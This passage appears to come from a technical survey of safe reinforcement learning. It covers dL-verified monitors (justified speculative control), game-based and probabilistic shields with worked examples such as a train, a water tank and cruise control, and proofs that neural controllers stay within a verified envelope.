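The learned model Lᵢ appears only in step 2, where `choose` uses it to pick an action uᵢ from the permitted set. The proof uses only the fact that uᵢ came from this set, and it does not involve the function `update`. The proof therefore holds whether an update corrects one entry of a table, takes a gradient step that changes the greedy action in a tenth of all states, or swaps in a different network. It also holds if the update fits the data badly or fits data that someone has tampered with. Fulton and Platzer mention Q-learning and A3C, a method that trains a neural network on the experience of several copies of the agent at once, as examples of algorithms that the theorem covers.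 Platzer (2019) concludes in *The Logical Path to Autonomous Cyber-Physical Systems* that engineers can run any reinforcement learning algorithm as a black box inside the monitored sandbox. Exploration is protected too, because random actions also come from the permitted set.

This freedom depends on `choose` returning only actions from the set it receives. A network that scores every action will sometimes score a forbidden one highest, so the program has to remove forbidden actions before it takes the maximum. Random exploration must also draw only from the permitted set, and a programmer could easily write it to draw from all of A by mistake. `update` may change anything in Lᵢ but must not change the monitors, which is one more reason to keep the monitors in separate memory.

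Step 5 requires a model monitor that is true for every transition the model allows. The stricter kind of formula that ModelPlex sometimes produces isn't enough, because a false alarm from the model monitor sends JSC to line 6 and lifts the restriction even though the world is behaving as modeled. A false alarm from the controller monitor only keeps the agent from taking a safe action. The train's model monitor meets the requirement in theory, but it contains equations between measured numbers, so a speed reading that is off by a millionth violates `v⁺ = v + at`. When a comparison is doubtful, Bohrer and colleagues' sandbox uses the fallback action, whereas the basic version of JSC gives the agent more freedom.

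### What the theorem assumes about the agent's situation

Besides an accurate model, Theorem 1 assumes that the agent observes the whole state, starts in a suitable state and always has a permitted action available.

Fulton and Platzer assume that the agent observes the entire state directly. For the train, this means exact values for position and speed. Hunt and colleagues object that such methods, in which they include JSC, read noiseless object positions from inside a simulator, while a robot has to infer them from imperfect sensors. Their own system works from images. They train an object detector on synthetic pictures, made by pasting one image of each relevant object onto a background, and feed its output to a controller monitor from a verified dL model. They assume that the detector is never off by more than some distance ε and build that distance into the envelope. If only the train's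 position were uncertain, comparing the predicted stopping point with e − ε instead of e would be enough.

This replaces the assumption of perfect perception with an assumption of bounded error. Hunt and colleagues call their assumptions mild and reasonable for most practical systems, but bounded error is hard to establish for a neural detector. Fulton and Platzer's *Safe AI for CPS* describes even specifying what correct perception means as an open problem. Platzer similarly says that the proofs reduce control error to zero if sensing errors stay within bounds, and that the real difficulty is finding convincing evidence for those bounds. Policy updates have little bearing on this problem unless the same network both perceives and acts. In that case, an update could change how the system measures its own state, and the monitor would receive its inputs from the component it is supposed to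 check.

The starting state must satisfy init. If someone switches JSC on in a train at 98 metres travelling at 10 metres per second, the train cannot stop before 123 metres, so no choice of action can help. Training a learning agent often involves many short episodes, each from a new starting state, so whoever resets the simulator or the robot must put it into a state that satisfies init every time.

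The set of permitted actions must never be empty. The algorithm assumes this, and Hunt and colleagues state the assumption explicitly. In Fulton and Platzer's formal definition, all three sequences end when `choose` has nothing to choose from. The theorem covers only the states before that point, but a real train would keep moving. The separate proof that the controller always has a permitted action, `Inv → ⟨ctrl⟩ true`, mostly addresses this problem. However, JSC filters the learner's own list of actions, so that list must include the fallback action. If the envelope permits every acceleration between −B and A that passes a test, but an engineer gives the learner only "coast" and "accelerate", the filtered list can be empty when the train needs to brake, even though the proof about ctrl still holds.

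### Following a car

To try the algorithm out, Fulton and Platzer used adaptive cruise control, in which a car follows another and must not hit it. The model describes the pair by the gap r between them and the relative speed w, which is positive when the gap is growing. In the notation of the train example, it reads as follows:

```
init   ≡  A > 0 ∧ B > 0 ∧ T > 0 ∧ r ≥ 0 ∧ r ≥ w²/(2A)
ctrl   ≡  (a := A)
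          ∪ (?(r + wT − BT²/2 ≥ (w − BT)²/(2A)); a := −B)
          ∪ (?(w = 0); a := 0)
plant  ≡  c := 0; {r′ = w, w′ = a, c′ = 1 & c ≤ T}
safe   ≡  r ≥ 0
```

(The printed model leaves out `c := 0`, which restarts the clock in each round. Without it, all the rounds together could last no more than T seconds.)

A is now the rate at which the follower can drop back relative to the leader, and B is the rate at which it can close in. Dropping back needs no test for the same reason that braking needed none for the train: it leaves r − w²/(2A) unchanged. Closing in has to pass a test that covers the next T seconds. The follower may hold the relative speed only when the two cars move at exactly the same speed.

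A follower that only drops back satisfies the model, because dropping back is always permitted. Fulton and Platzer acknowledge this, and their slides list as a general drawback that verification establishes what is safe but not what is useful. The learner has to find the useful behaviour within the envelope.

Fulton and Platzer divided the states into a finite grid so that a Q-table could cover them, and trained one learner with JSC and one without. After 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 training steps, they extracted each learner's policy and ran it from every starting state on the grid except those where even the strongest braking would end in a crash. That left 12,848 starting states. In each run, the follower either crashed, fell so far behind that it lost the leader, or followed steadily.

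| Training steps | Learner | Crashed | Fell behind | Followed steadily |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | with JSC | 0 | 12,559 | 289 |
| 1,000 | without | 10,644 | 2,162 | 42 |
| 10,000 | with JSC | 0 | 12,538 | 310 |
| 10,000 | without | 10,462 | 2,291 | 95 |
| 100,000 | with JSC | 0 | 12,375 | 473 |
| 100,000 | without | 10,492 | 2,284 | 72 |

The ordinary learner crashed from more than 80% of the starting states at every stage. With JSC there were no crashes, and Fulton and Platzer report that the agent never entered an unsafe state during training either. Only the training result follows directly from Theorem 1, since a policy extracted afterwards needs a separate argument. Given the theorem, the absence of crashes and unsafe states mainly shows that the monitors, grid and simulator fitted together well enough for the proof to apply. This is worth checking because an experiment can depend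 on hand-written code that the proof doesn't cover. For their 2019 simulations, for example, Fulton and Platzer translated the monitors into Python by hand.

The results in the other two columns are much weaker. Fulton and Platzer write that JSC fell behind significantly less often than ordinary Q-learning, but their table shows that it fell behind more than five times as often. They are right that it followed steadily from more starting states, three to seven times as many. But after 100,000 steps the JSC policy still lost the leader from 96% of the starting states, which makes these policies safe but mostly useless.

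Fulton and Platzer also conclude that learning with JSC is more efficient. The steady column favours JSC overall, but shows no consistent advantage once crashed runs are excluded. Among the remaining runs, the ordinary learner followed steadily in 1.9%, 4.0% and 3.1% at the three stages, and JSC in 2.2%, 2.4% and 3.7%. The comparison is rough, because the ordinary learner may have survived from easier starting states. But on these figures neither learner was clearly better at following, and the envelope mainly turned crashes into falling behind. The table also gives a single number for each condition, with no indication of how much repeated training runs would vary.

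Both learners had probably learned little. With three actions and at least 12,848 states, the table has at least 38,544 entries, and if a training step is a single transition, 1,000 steps can correct at most 1,000 of them. In states the agent never visited, the table doesn't show which permitted action is better, and dropping back is always permitted. A hundred times more training raised the number of steady runs with JSC only from 289 to 473 and hardly changed the ordinary learner's results. Fulton and Platzer call their experiments preliminary and leave richer environments and stronger learning algorithms to later work.

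An envelope should help learning because, as Platzer argues, a monitor identifies a dangerous action at once, whereas an ordinary learner has to crash first and then work out which earlier action was to blame. Hunt and colleagues provide better evidence than the 2018 table. They combined a dL controller monitor with proximal policy optimization, a common method for training neural networks, and tested it on four tasks, including a version of adaptive cruise control, repeating each experiment at least four times. Their agents entered no unsafe states. On the tasks where the most rewarding behaviour was also safe, they learned about as fast as the unrestricted agents and earned similar or higher rewards. So the poor driving in the 2018 experiment was probably due more to the small Q-table and short training than to the envelope.

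## Shields computed from a finite model

Justified speculative control needs an envelope that a person has written and proved safe. If a system has finitely many states, an algorithm can instead compute the permitted actions for every state from a set of rules and a model of the environment. A shield is a component that removes or replaces all other actions before they reach the environment. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2025) reviews the literature on shields.

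### From traffic lights to learning agents

The idea comes from hardware design. Bloem, Könighofer and colleagues (2015), in *Shield Synthesis*, use the example of a traffic light controller where a farm road crosses a highway. The controller may have to coordinate with other lights, respond to pedestrians' buttons and optimise traffic flow, which can make it too complex to verify. But the rules that matter for safety are short:

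- The two roads never have green at the same time.
- Both roads have red while an emergency vehicle is approaching.
- Green never passes from one road to the other without a moment of red for both.

The shield sits between the controller and the lights and corrects any output that breaks a rule. A shield could obey the rules by always showing red to both roads, so Bloem and colleagues add a second requirement, minimum interference, which means that the shield changes the output only when it has to, and as little as possible.

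They compute the shield without looking at the controller's design, so the same shield works for any controller. They point out that this makes the shield robust against design changes, which for a learning agent include every policy update. They add that a certifier needs to examine only the shield or the program that generated it.

The lights can turn red at any moment, whatever the traffic does. Physical systems are harder to shield because a bad outcome can become unavoidable long before it happens, as with the train. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) therefore gave the algorithm that computes the shield a model of the environment as well as the rules.

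### The specification, the abstraction and the game

One of their examples is a hot water tank that holds 100 litres. The agent opens and closes the inlet valve to try to save heating energy, and has to learn how energy use depends on the water level. Between 1 and 2 litres flow in per second while the valve is open, and none while it is closed. Between 0 and 1 litre flows out per second at all times. The tank must not overflow or run dry, and the valve must keep each new setting for at least three seconds to limit wear.

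Alshiekh and colleagues write these rules in linear temporal logic, a language for describing sequences of steps. G means "at every step" and X means "at the next step", with one step per second:

```
G(level > 0)  ∧  G(level < 100)
∧  G((open ∧ X close) → (XX close ∧ XXX close))
∧  G((close ∧ X open) → (XX open ∧ XXX open))
```

The third condition means that if the valve is open now and closed at the next step, it stays closed for two more steps. The fourth condition is the same for opening. As with any safety specification, a violation shows up after finitely many steps. An algorithm can therefore translate the specification into a safety automaton, a finite machine that reads the run step by step and enters an error state when the run breaks a rule. The tank's automaton has to track how long the valve has held its setting.

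The second ingredient is an abstraction of the environment, which is also a finite automaton. It must allow everything the real environment can do, and it may allow more. The tank's abstraction describes how the level can change each second. It leaves out the heater, which affects only the reward.

The algorithm combines the two automata into a game whose states are pairs of states, one from each automaton. In every round, the environment player picks the next observation and the system player picks an action. The system loses if the specification is violated while the environment is still behaving as the abstraction allows. The environment player represents everything that might happen, much like the choices in a hybrid program.

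The winning region is the set of game states from which the system can ensure that it never reaches a failure state. To find it, the algorithm starts with all states that are not failures and repeatedly removes those in which every available action could lead outside the set. It stops when there are no more states to remove, which must happen because the number of states is finite. The shield then permits an action exactly when the action is certain to keep the game inside the winning region.

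The winning region is an invariant in the sense used for the train. Every state in it also has at least one permitted action, because the algorithm removes states that have none. The construction therefore guarantees that an action is always available, which a dL user has to prove separately.

### Why the valve may not open at 94 litres

The tank's game has 602 states. One represents all failures, and another represents all departures from the abstraction. The other 600 are probably the combinations of 100 water levels and six valve conditions (open or closed, for one, two, or at least three seconds).

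The shield forbids opening the valve when the level is above 93 litres. The reason becomes clear when one works backwards from an overflow, counting in whole litres:

- If the valve has been open for two seconds, it must stay open for a third. At 98 litres or more, the tank could reach 100, so these states drop out.
- If the valve has been open for one second, it must stay open for the next. At 96 litres or more, the tank could reach 98 and enter one of the states just removed, so these states drop out too.
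- If the valve is closed and the agent opens it at 94 litres or more, the tank could be at 96 a second later. The shield therefore forbids opening.

In the worst case, a tank at 93 litres rises to 95, 97 and then 99 litres, after which the valve may close. A tank at 94 litres with its valve closed is still in the winning region because the valve can stay closed; the only action ruled out is opening it.

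The lower limit works the same way. If the valve closes at 4 litres, the level can fall to 3, 2 and 1 before the valve may open again. Once it opens, the inflow at least matches the outflow. Closing at 3 litres could empty the tank, so the shield keeps the valve open until the level reaches 4. Alshiekh and colleagues' program computed the tank's shield in less than a second.

### Before or after the agent

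A shield can act before or after the agent chooses an action. A preemptive shield gives the agent a list of permitted actions to choose from, which is how justified speculative control uses its controller monitor. A post-posed shield checks the agent's chosen action, then passes it to the environment if it is permitted or replaces it if it is forbidden, as the sandbox built by Bohrer and colleagues does.

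A post-posed shield works with almost any agent, including one whose policy no longer changes, and the agent needs no information about the shield. It also replaces unsafe actions caused by programming errors in the agent's random exploration. However, the action it substitutes may be a poor choice. Alshiekh and colleagues reduce this problem by letting the agent submit several actions in order of preference. The shield executes the first safe one and picks its own only if none of them is safe. Whether the shield comes before or after the agent affects how the agent learns, including what reward it should receive for a replaced action, but only permitted actions are executed in either position.

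### Correctness and minimal interference

Alshiekh and colleagues prove that every run the learner, shield and environment can produce together satisfies the specification, and that the shield always leaves at least one action. Like the proof for justified speculative control, theirs is an induction that does not depend on the learner, but its invariant is the winning region. The proof assumes that the abstraction covers everything the real environment does, that the shield receives correct observations, and that the run starts in the winning region.

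If the environment does something that the abstraction rules out, the system player wins. Without this convention, the environment player could always win by making physically impossible moves, and no shield would exist. But the convention also means that the shield permits every action once the abstraction has failed, as in justified speculative control.

The minimal-interference result is that the shield blocks an action only if, in some environment that fits both the abstraction and everything observed so far, the action would create a risk of violation that no later behaviour could remove. Interference is therefore minimal only relative to the abstraction. If the tank's inlet pipe never delivered more than 1.5 litres per second, opening the valve at 94 litres would be safe, since the level could reach at most 98.5 litres. The abstraction allows 2 litres per second, so the shield must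 still block the action.

A rough abstraction can be enough in practice. In one experiment, Alshiekh and colleagues trained a neural network to drive a simulated car around a block. The shield's only input was which side of the car had a wall less than 60 pixels away, and the shield took two seconds to compute. The shielded car never crashed, while the unshielded one was still crashing at the end of training.

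### Compared with a proof in dL

| | Envelope proved in dL | Shield computed from a finite model |
|---|---|---|
| State space | Real-valued variables, so infinitely many states | Finitely many states; continuous quantities have to be rounded |
| Time | Differential equations; the proof covers every instant | Separate steps; the motion between them needs its own argument |
| Constants | Symbols; one proof covers all values of A, B, T and e | Numbers; new values require a new computation |
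| Human effort | Finding the envelope and the invariant, and guiding the proof | Writing the rules and a conservative abstraction |
| Width | As wide as the designer managed to prove safe | As wide as the abstraction allows |
| What has to be right | The plant, the prover's core and the arithmetic solvers | The abstraction and the program that solves the game |

The number of states is the main practical limit. A train with a top speed of 50 metres per second on 10 kilometres of track has 10,000 × 500 = 5 million states if its position is rounded to 1 metre and its speed to 0.1 metres per second. Two such trains together have 25 trillion. Designers can often avoid this growth by leaving out whatever doesn't affect safety. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) describes a shield for an agent that plays Pacman on a map with 28 free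 cells. The coins can lie in 2²⁸ arrangements, about 268 million, but they don't affect whether the ghost catches Pacman. Without them, 4,624 states remain.

A system that changes continuously can break a rule between two steps and be back within it at the next. The tank's shield can check the level just once per second only because the level never falls while the valve is open and never rises while it is closed, so the level is highest and lowest when the valve switches. For a faster or less regular system, ruling out violations between steps requires reasoning about the continuous motion, which dL is designed for. A shield computed by a game solver for a moving vehicle therefore still needs a proof about physics. That proof becomes part of showing that the abstraction is conservative, a step people may be tempted to skip.

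A finished shield has the advantage of being finite, so it can be checked directly. Alshiekh and colleagues' proof covers the construction, but the program that carries it out could still contain errors. A short independent program could go through the tank's 602 states and confirm that every permitted action keeps the tank in the winning region.

### When some risk is unavoidable

The shields described so far block any action that could lead to failure, however improbable. In some environments this leaves the agent with almost no permitted actions, and in others no behaviour is entirely safe. For such cases, *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields* (Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues, 2018) introduced shields that permit some risk. The natural goal is to keep the probability of ever reaching a bad state below a limit, but this is much harder to achieve for every policy.

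Limiting the risk of each step separately is not enough. If every step carries an independent 1% risk of failure, the probability of at least one failure in 100 steps is

`1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 1 − 0.366 = 0.634`

or about 63%. To keep the whole run at 1%, each step could carry only about 0.01%. If the run has no fixed length, any constant risk per step leads to failure sooner or later. The train's theorem covers journeys of any length only because each round preserves the invariant with certainty.

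Jansen and colleagues' shield blocks an action if its risk is more than a chosen factor times that of the safest action available in the same state. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) shows with a small example why such a rule guarantees nothing about the whole run. (An MDP, or Markov decision process, is the standard model of a random environment, in which each action in each state leads to the next state with fixed probabilities.) The agent makes two decisions in a row, each between an action without risk and one with a 10% risk of failure. A final step then carries a 10% risk whatever the agent does. In either decision, the risky action raises the remaining risk from 10% to 19% if the agent is careful afterwards. A shield that tolerates a doubling of the risk therefore permits both risky actions, and a policy that takes both fails with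 probability 1 − 0.9³ = 27.1%.

If the limit is 20%, one risky action is acceptable but two are not. The shield has to track whether the agent has already taken one, so its decision depends on past actions as well as the current state.

### A limit on policy independence

Even perfect memory doesn't completely solve the problem. Suppose the limit is 50%, and a coin toss sends the agent into one of two rooms. Each room offers a cautious action, which is safe, and a reckless action, which always ends in failure. A policy that is reckless in either room alone fails half the time, which is within the limit, but a policy that is reckless in both rooms always fails.

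Suppose the agent is in the left room and proposes the reckless action. If the shield blocks it, the shield interferes with the acceptable policy that is reckless only on the left. If the shield permits it, the shield has to block the reckless action in the right room whenever the coin falls the other way, which interferes with the policy that is reckless only on the right. The right decision depends on what the policy would have done in the other room, but no single run visits both.

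Heck and colleagues use this argument to prove that for every limit strictly between 0 and 1, there is a five-state environment in which no shield can both make every policy safe and leave every safe policy unchanged. At a limit of 0, the classical shield does both. A single run is enough to tell whether that run has hit a bad state, but the probability of hitting one also depends on what the policy does on the branches the run did not take.

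The theorem implies that a shield that guarantees safety for every policy has to refuse some policies that would have been safe. Heck and colleagues examine several compromises. Their pessimistic shield assumes that the policy behaves as dangerously as possible on all the branches not taken. It makes every policy safe, but in their experiments it permitted no more than the classical shield. Their optimistic shield assumes the safest possible behaviour on those branches. It permits every safe policy, but in the two-room example it would also permit the policy that always fails.

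A saturated shield is safe and cannot permit any further policy without becoming unsafe. In the example, one such shield permits recklessness only on the left and another only on the right, so the designer has to favour one group of policies over another. Heck and colleagues approximate saturated shields. They start with only the safest actions and add choices from recorded runs as long as the worst policy the shield permits stays within the limit. These runs can come from a log collected in advance (offline) or from the agent's earlier episodes (online).

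These shields were tested in four environments with three agents and three limits. The following figures are for a drone delivery task with 1,859 states, a limit of 0.2, and an agent that pursues its reward and ignores safety.

| Shield | Probability of failure | Share of choices permitted |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.240 | – |
| Classical | 0.000 | 20.7% |
| Variant of Jansen and colleagues' rule | 0.240 | 100% |
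| Built offline from logs | 0.200 | 65.6% |
| Built online | 0.160 | 53.8% |

The shields built from records did no better than the classical shield when the agent acted at random in the same environment. Both kinds permitted 72.2% of choices. The variant of Jansen and colleagues' rule permitted 83.9% and happened to stay within the limit. A random agent probably repeats itself too rarely for the records to help much.

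These guarantees hold for policies that are random or depend on the whole history of the run, so they also cover an agent whose policy changes during an episode. But they require more assumptions than a controller monitor does. Heck and colleagues' shields need the environment's exact transition probabilities. They also need the policy's action probabilities, not just the chosen action, so the program that samples the action must follow the declared probabilities.

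The limit also applies to one episode at a time. If the chance of failure in each episode reaches a 1% limit, the chance of a failure within 100 episodes is again about 63%, and within 1,000 it is almost certain. Training often takes many more episodes than that. A probabilistic shield can keep the failure rate low under every policy in the sequence, but it can't guarantee that the whole sequence will be failure-free.

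### Risk budgets and unknown probabilities

In practice, designers rarely know the transition probabilities. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues estimate them from samples and build a shield that allows for the estimation error. The shield works with a budget for risk, which starts at the permitted probability of failure, p. Whenever the agent picks an action, it also assigns a budget to each state that might come next, subject to three conditions:

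- The average of these budgets, weighted by the transition probabilities, is at most the current budget.
- No state receives less than an upper bound on the risk that remains there if the agent acts as safely as possible from then on.
- A state in which the specification has already been violated receives 1.

The average budget therefore never grows. Every failing run ends with a budget of 1, so the probability of failure can't exceed the initial budget p. This limit on the budget is the probabilistic counterpart of an invariant, and it holds on average rather than in every run.

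In the two-room example, the agent starts with a budget of 0.5. It can assign 1 to the left room and 0 to the right, or the reverse, but not 1 to both. It must set these budgets before the coin lands. Heck and colleagues' shields never receive this information, so their impossibility theorem doesn't apply here. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that for every safe policy there is a permitted one that earns almost as much reward, if the budget bounds are accurate and each history in the abstraction corresponds to only one history in the full environment. This guarantee requires the shield to receive budgets as well as actions. In their implementation, a simple rule sets the budgets by spreading the spare risk evenly, so the agent may not get the full benefit.

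Hamel-De le Court and colleagues compute an interval for each unknown transition probability, chosen so that all the true values lie inside their intervals with 95% confidence. With 1,000 transitions, for example, each interval may have only a 0.005% chance of missing the true value. The shield assumes that an adversary picks the worst values within these intervals at every step. If all the true values lie inside, every policy that follows the shield satisfies the specification with probability at least 1 − p in the real environment. Samples alone cannot prove that an unseen transition is impossible, so the user has to supply either a list of the possible transitions or a minimum probability for any that exist.

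The remaining 5% is separate from the risk p. It comes from the samples, which the designers collect once, before training, so it does not grow with the number of policy updates. But if an interval misses the true value, the guarantee may fail for every policy the agent learns afterwards.

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues tested the method in six small environments, using 10 to 20,000 samples for each state and action. When samples were scarce, a shield built from point estimates often broke the limit, though it frequently earned high rewards. The robust shields stayed within the limit, and as the number of samples grew, their rewards approached those of a shield built with perfect knowledge of the environment. With too few samples, the intervals in one version of Pacman were so wide that no shield could meet the limit.

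The evidence for safety in these experiments is weaker than it looks, because each evaluation used only 15 episodes, with three training runs per setting. In the standard Pacman task, where the limit on failures was 5%, a policy that failed 10% of the time would still have about a one in five chance of completing 15 episodes without a failure. The case for the robust shield therefore rests mainly on the theorem, and the experiments are better evidence of how much reward the agent loses by using the shield.

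## Why a shielded policy may be unsafe on its own

Every guarantee so far applies to a policy combined with a monitor or a shield. None shows that the policy is safe on its own, though people may start to read the guarantees that way after a long period of training without accidents. The reckless train policy, for example, always proposes acceleration. With the monitor in place, the train came to rest exactly at the end of its authority, but without the monitor it would pass the 100-metre mark after about five seconds, travelling at 22 metres per second and still accelerating.

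*Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) expresses the distinction in symbols. Let π be the policy, and let ∇(s) be the set of actions that the shield permits in state s. The shielded policy π_∇ then satisfies two conditions:

```
π_∇(s) ∈ ∇(s)       in every state s
π_∇(s) = π(s)       whenever π(s) ∈ ∇(s)
```

The safety theorem is about π_∇. It leaves open how often π itself would choose an action outside ∇(s).

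If the shield always substitutes the same action in a given state, two policies that differ only in their forbidden proposals produce the same π_∇. The record of a train's journeys can therefore be identical whether the policy brakes in time or relies on the shield to brake. To tell the two policies apart, the operator has to log proposed actions as well as executed ones. Even a log with no refused proposals covers only the states the train visited.

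### What the learner records for a replaced action

Whether the policy learns to avoid forbidden actions depends partly on how the program scores a refused proposal. Suppose the policy proposes acceleration, the monitor refuses, and the train brakes. The learner can record that braking led to the observed reward and next state. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends that the critic, the part of a learner that estimates future reward, learn from the executed action and not only from the proposed one. The learner may also record a reward for the proposed acceleration. Alshiekh and colleagues discuss using either a punishment, meaning a negative reward that the designer sets, or the reward that braking earned.

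A Q-table shows the difference. Take the train at 17.5 metres and 18 metres per second, where the monitor refuses acceleration. Suppose, for illustration, that each second of the journey costs one point and that the best permitted journey from this state costs 12 points in total. The table's entry for braking then approaches −12. The entry for acceleration depends on the program:

| Record for the forbidden acceleration | Its entry in the table | Choice if someone removes the monitor |
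|---|---|---|
| A punishment of −100 | approaches −100 | brake |
| The reward that braking earned | approaches −12 | either, since the entries tie |
| Nothing, because a preemptive shield never offers the action | stays at its starting value, say 0 | accelerate |

Punishment gives the best result here, but Alshiekh and colleagues point out that it does not guarantee a final policy free of unsafe actions. The learner receives a punishment only for actions it has proposed in states it has visited. If the policy is a neural network, a later update for other states can raise the estimated value of an unsafe action again. A punishment of −5 instead of −100 would also be too small, because acceleration would still rank above braking.

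If a refused proposal to accelerate earns the reward for the braking that replaces it, the learner cannot distinguish the two actions. Alshiekh and colleagues expect the learned policy to include unsafe actions in this case, and consider this harmless as long as the shield replaces them with safe ones. The policy's proposals in such states may also be unstable, because a tiny change in the estimated values can change which action ranks higher.

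Justified speculative control belongs in the last row. The learner never tries a forbidden action, so its estimate of that action's value never changes. When rewards are mostly negative, experience pushes the estimates for permitted actions below their starting value, leaving the forbidden action with the highest estimate. Without the monitor, the policy would then favor that action in the states where the monitor had blocked it. When rewards are mostly positive, the opposite tends to happen. The safety of the unprotected policy would therefore depend on an arbitrary choice of reward scale.

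Alshiekh and colleagues conclude that the shield has to stay on after training under either reward scheme. *Compositional shield synthesis for safe reinforcement learning in partial observability* (2025) adds two reasons. An agent may keep exploring after training, and the reward may not reflect the safety rule at all. For example, a car rewarded only for arriving with enough fuel gets no reward signal to avoid collisions.

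### What convergence promises

Tabular Q-learning's estimates are guaranteed to converge to the correct values if it keeps trying every action in every state and reduces its step size at a suitable rate. This guarantee assumes a Markov decision process, and a shield could break that assumption because it changes what happens after the agent proposes an action.

Alshiekh and colleagues deal with this by treating the shield as part of the environment. Each state of the combined process pairs an environment state with a shield state. The process moves as the environment would under the agent's proposed action if the shield permits it, and under the shield's replacement action otherwise. The result is a Markov decision process, so every algorithm that converges on ordinary Markov decision processes also converges on this one.

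This works only if the learner observes the shield's state too. The water tank's shield tracks how long the valve has held its setting. A learner that saw only the water level could not predict whether proposing "open" at 50 litres would open the valve. The train's monitor has no memory, so its learner needs to observe only position and speed.

The shield must also choose replacement actions by a fixed rule, which may involve chance and may depend on the state and the learner's proposals. The shield in *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* replaces a refused action with the permitted action that has the highest Q-value. This replacement changes as the learner's estimates change, but the argument still applies if we treat the learner as proposing a ranking of all its actions, from which the shield takes the first permitted one.

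A learner that converges under a shield has found a policy that is optimal for the environment and shield combined. In that combined process, proposing a forbidden acceleration has the same effect as braking, because the shield replaces the acceleration with braking. If the learner also receives the reward for braking, an optimal policy can include many forbidden proposals, so the learner can converge and still depend on the shield for safety. The convergence guarantee is weaker for neural networks, because Q-learning with a network can fail to converge even without a shield.

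### How shields affect learning in practice

Alshiekh and colleagues compared shielded and unshielded learners in four settings. In two grid worlds, a robot had to visit coloured regions in a fixed order. On the smaller grid it had to avoid walls and could not stay on a bomb for more than two steps. On the larger grid it also had to avoid another agent that circled the centre. Only unshielded learners had negative rewards, and the shielded ones tended to learn faster. One reason is that the learner can correct several table entries after a single refusal. If it submits three ranked actions and the shield refuses them all, it can update four entries in one step.

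On the larger grid, the only learner that found the optimal path submitted three ranked actions at a time and was not punished for refused ones. The others, which were punished or submitted one action at a time, settled on a worse path. So in this experiment the best performance came from the reward scheme that gives a policy no reason to avoid forbidden actions.

The other settings showed smaller effects or simpler ones:

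- **Driving.** The shielded network, trained without punishments, learned faster than the unshielded one.
- **Seaquest.** In this Atari game, a submarine collects divers. The shield made it surface before its oxygen ran out, and stopped it from surfacing with plenty of oxygen and no divers. Learning performance stayed about the same.
- **Water tank.** Q-learning and SARSA, a similar table-based method, found an optimal policy with and without the shield, but they got there much sooner with it.

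Alshiekh and colleagues do not say how often they repeated these runs, and they did not test any shielded learner after removing its shield.

*Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Pranger and Könighofer, 2026) tests preemptive shields on agents that use neural networks and reports averages over five runs. In one of its grid worlds, the agent crosses slippery tiles next to lava. The shields permitted an action only if its risk was at most 1%, or 0.1% in a stricter version, assuming the safest possible behaviour afterwards. Shielded agents reached high rewards early and fell into the lava only a few times, which is to be expected because the shields permit some risk. The unshielded agent also reached a reasonable reward, but it kept falling into the lava throughout training.

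In the other grid world, an adversary tried to catch the agent, and the shield permitted no risk. The shielded agent quickly learned to reach the goal, while the unshielded agent never learned to avoid the adversary and its reward stayed low. The shield probably helped because the agent no longer had to discover how to escape and could concentrate on reaching the goal.

These conditions were favourable because Pranger and Könighofer generated the shield's model automatically from the environment's own definition, so the two matched exactly. They also note that a post-posed shield can bias what the agent learns when it corrects an action. *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out that the replacement actions can lower performance. Still, the results from these small simulated tasks give little reason to worry that shielding generally prevents learning.

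### Taking the policy out of the shield

After training, an operator may want to freeze the policy and install it as an ordinary controller. Fulton and Platzer call this policy extraction. They state that the safety theorem for justified speculative control extends to extracted policies if the designer supplies a fallback policy known to be safe. They leave the formal definitions and proofs to a technical report, CMU-CS-17-127.

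The Q-table above suggests why they need the fallback. An extracted policy must return an action in every state, including states where the learner never found out which permitted action was best or where a forbidden action has the highest entry. The controller monitor, CM, can detect a forbidden choice but cannot supply a better one. A natural construction combines the two:

```
π_safe(s)  =  π(s)           if CM is true for π(s) in state s
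              fallback(s)    otherwise
```

A shielded policy can be defined to include its filter. If the policy is a table, an engineer could apply the filter in advance by checking every entry and overwriting any forbidden actions. The corrected table would need no controller monitor at runtime. But if each entry represents a range of positions and speeds, the check has to cover the whole range, not just its midpoint.

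In the cruise-control experiment, the policies extracted after training with justified speculative control caused no crashes as long as the simulator matched the verified model. But Fulton and Platzer do not say whether the monitor was active in these tests, so the result does not show that the policies were safe without it.

A neural network's input can be any of infinitely many combinations of position and speed, so its choices can't all be checked and corrected one by one. Showing that it never makes a forbidden choice requires a proof.

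### Proving that a network stays inside the envelope

Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024) describe how to construct such a proof in *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*. Their method, VerSAILLE, starts from an envelope that someone has already proved safe, together with its invariant and controller monitor. If g is the network and g(s) its output in state s, it is enough to show that

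`Inv(s) → CM(g(s), s)`

holds for every state s. In other words, whenever the invariant holds, the network's own choice passes the monitor.

To connect this condition to dL, Teuber and colleagues define a hybrid program α_g that behaves exactly like the network. They prove that if a sound verifier finds no state that satisfies the invariant and violates the monitor, then the formula

`init → [(α_g; plant)*] safe`

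is valid. The reason is the familiar induction, since every choice the network makes within the invariant is one that the envelope permits. Outside the invariant the network may behave absurdly, because the system never gets there.

The simplified car from the study by Prebet and colleagues is small enough to check by hand. It must keep its position p positive, and it chooses a velocity v that it holds for at most T seconds. The condition on the network is p > 0 → p + Tv > 0. Let T = 1, and consider a network with a single neuron of the most common kind, a ReLU, which returns its input if that is positive and 0 otherwise:

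`v = 1 − max(0, c − p)`

Suppose training has set the adjustable parameter c to 1. If p is at least 1, then v = 1 and p + v is positive. If p lies between 0 and 1, then v = p, so p + v = 2p, which is also positive. These two cases cover every state in the invariant, so the network is safe.

Now suppose an update changes c to 2. For positions between 0 and 2, the velocity becomes p − 1, so p + v = 2p − 1. This is zero or negative whenever p is at most 0.5. At p = 0.3, for example, the network outputs a velocity of −0.7, and one second later the car is at −0.4. Changing one parameter created an interval of unsafe states, and the earlier proof does not rule them out because it applies only to c = 1.

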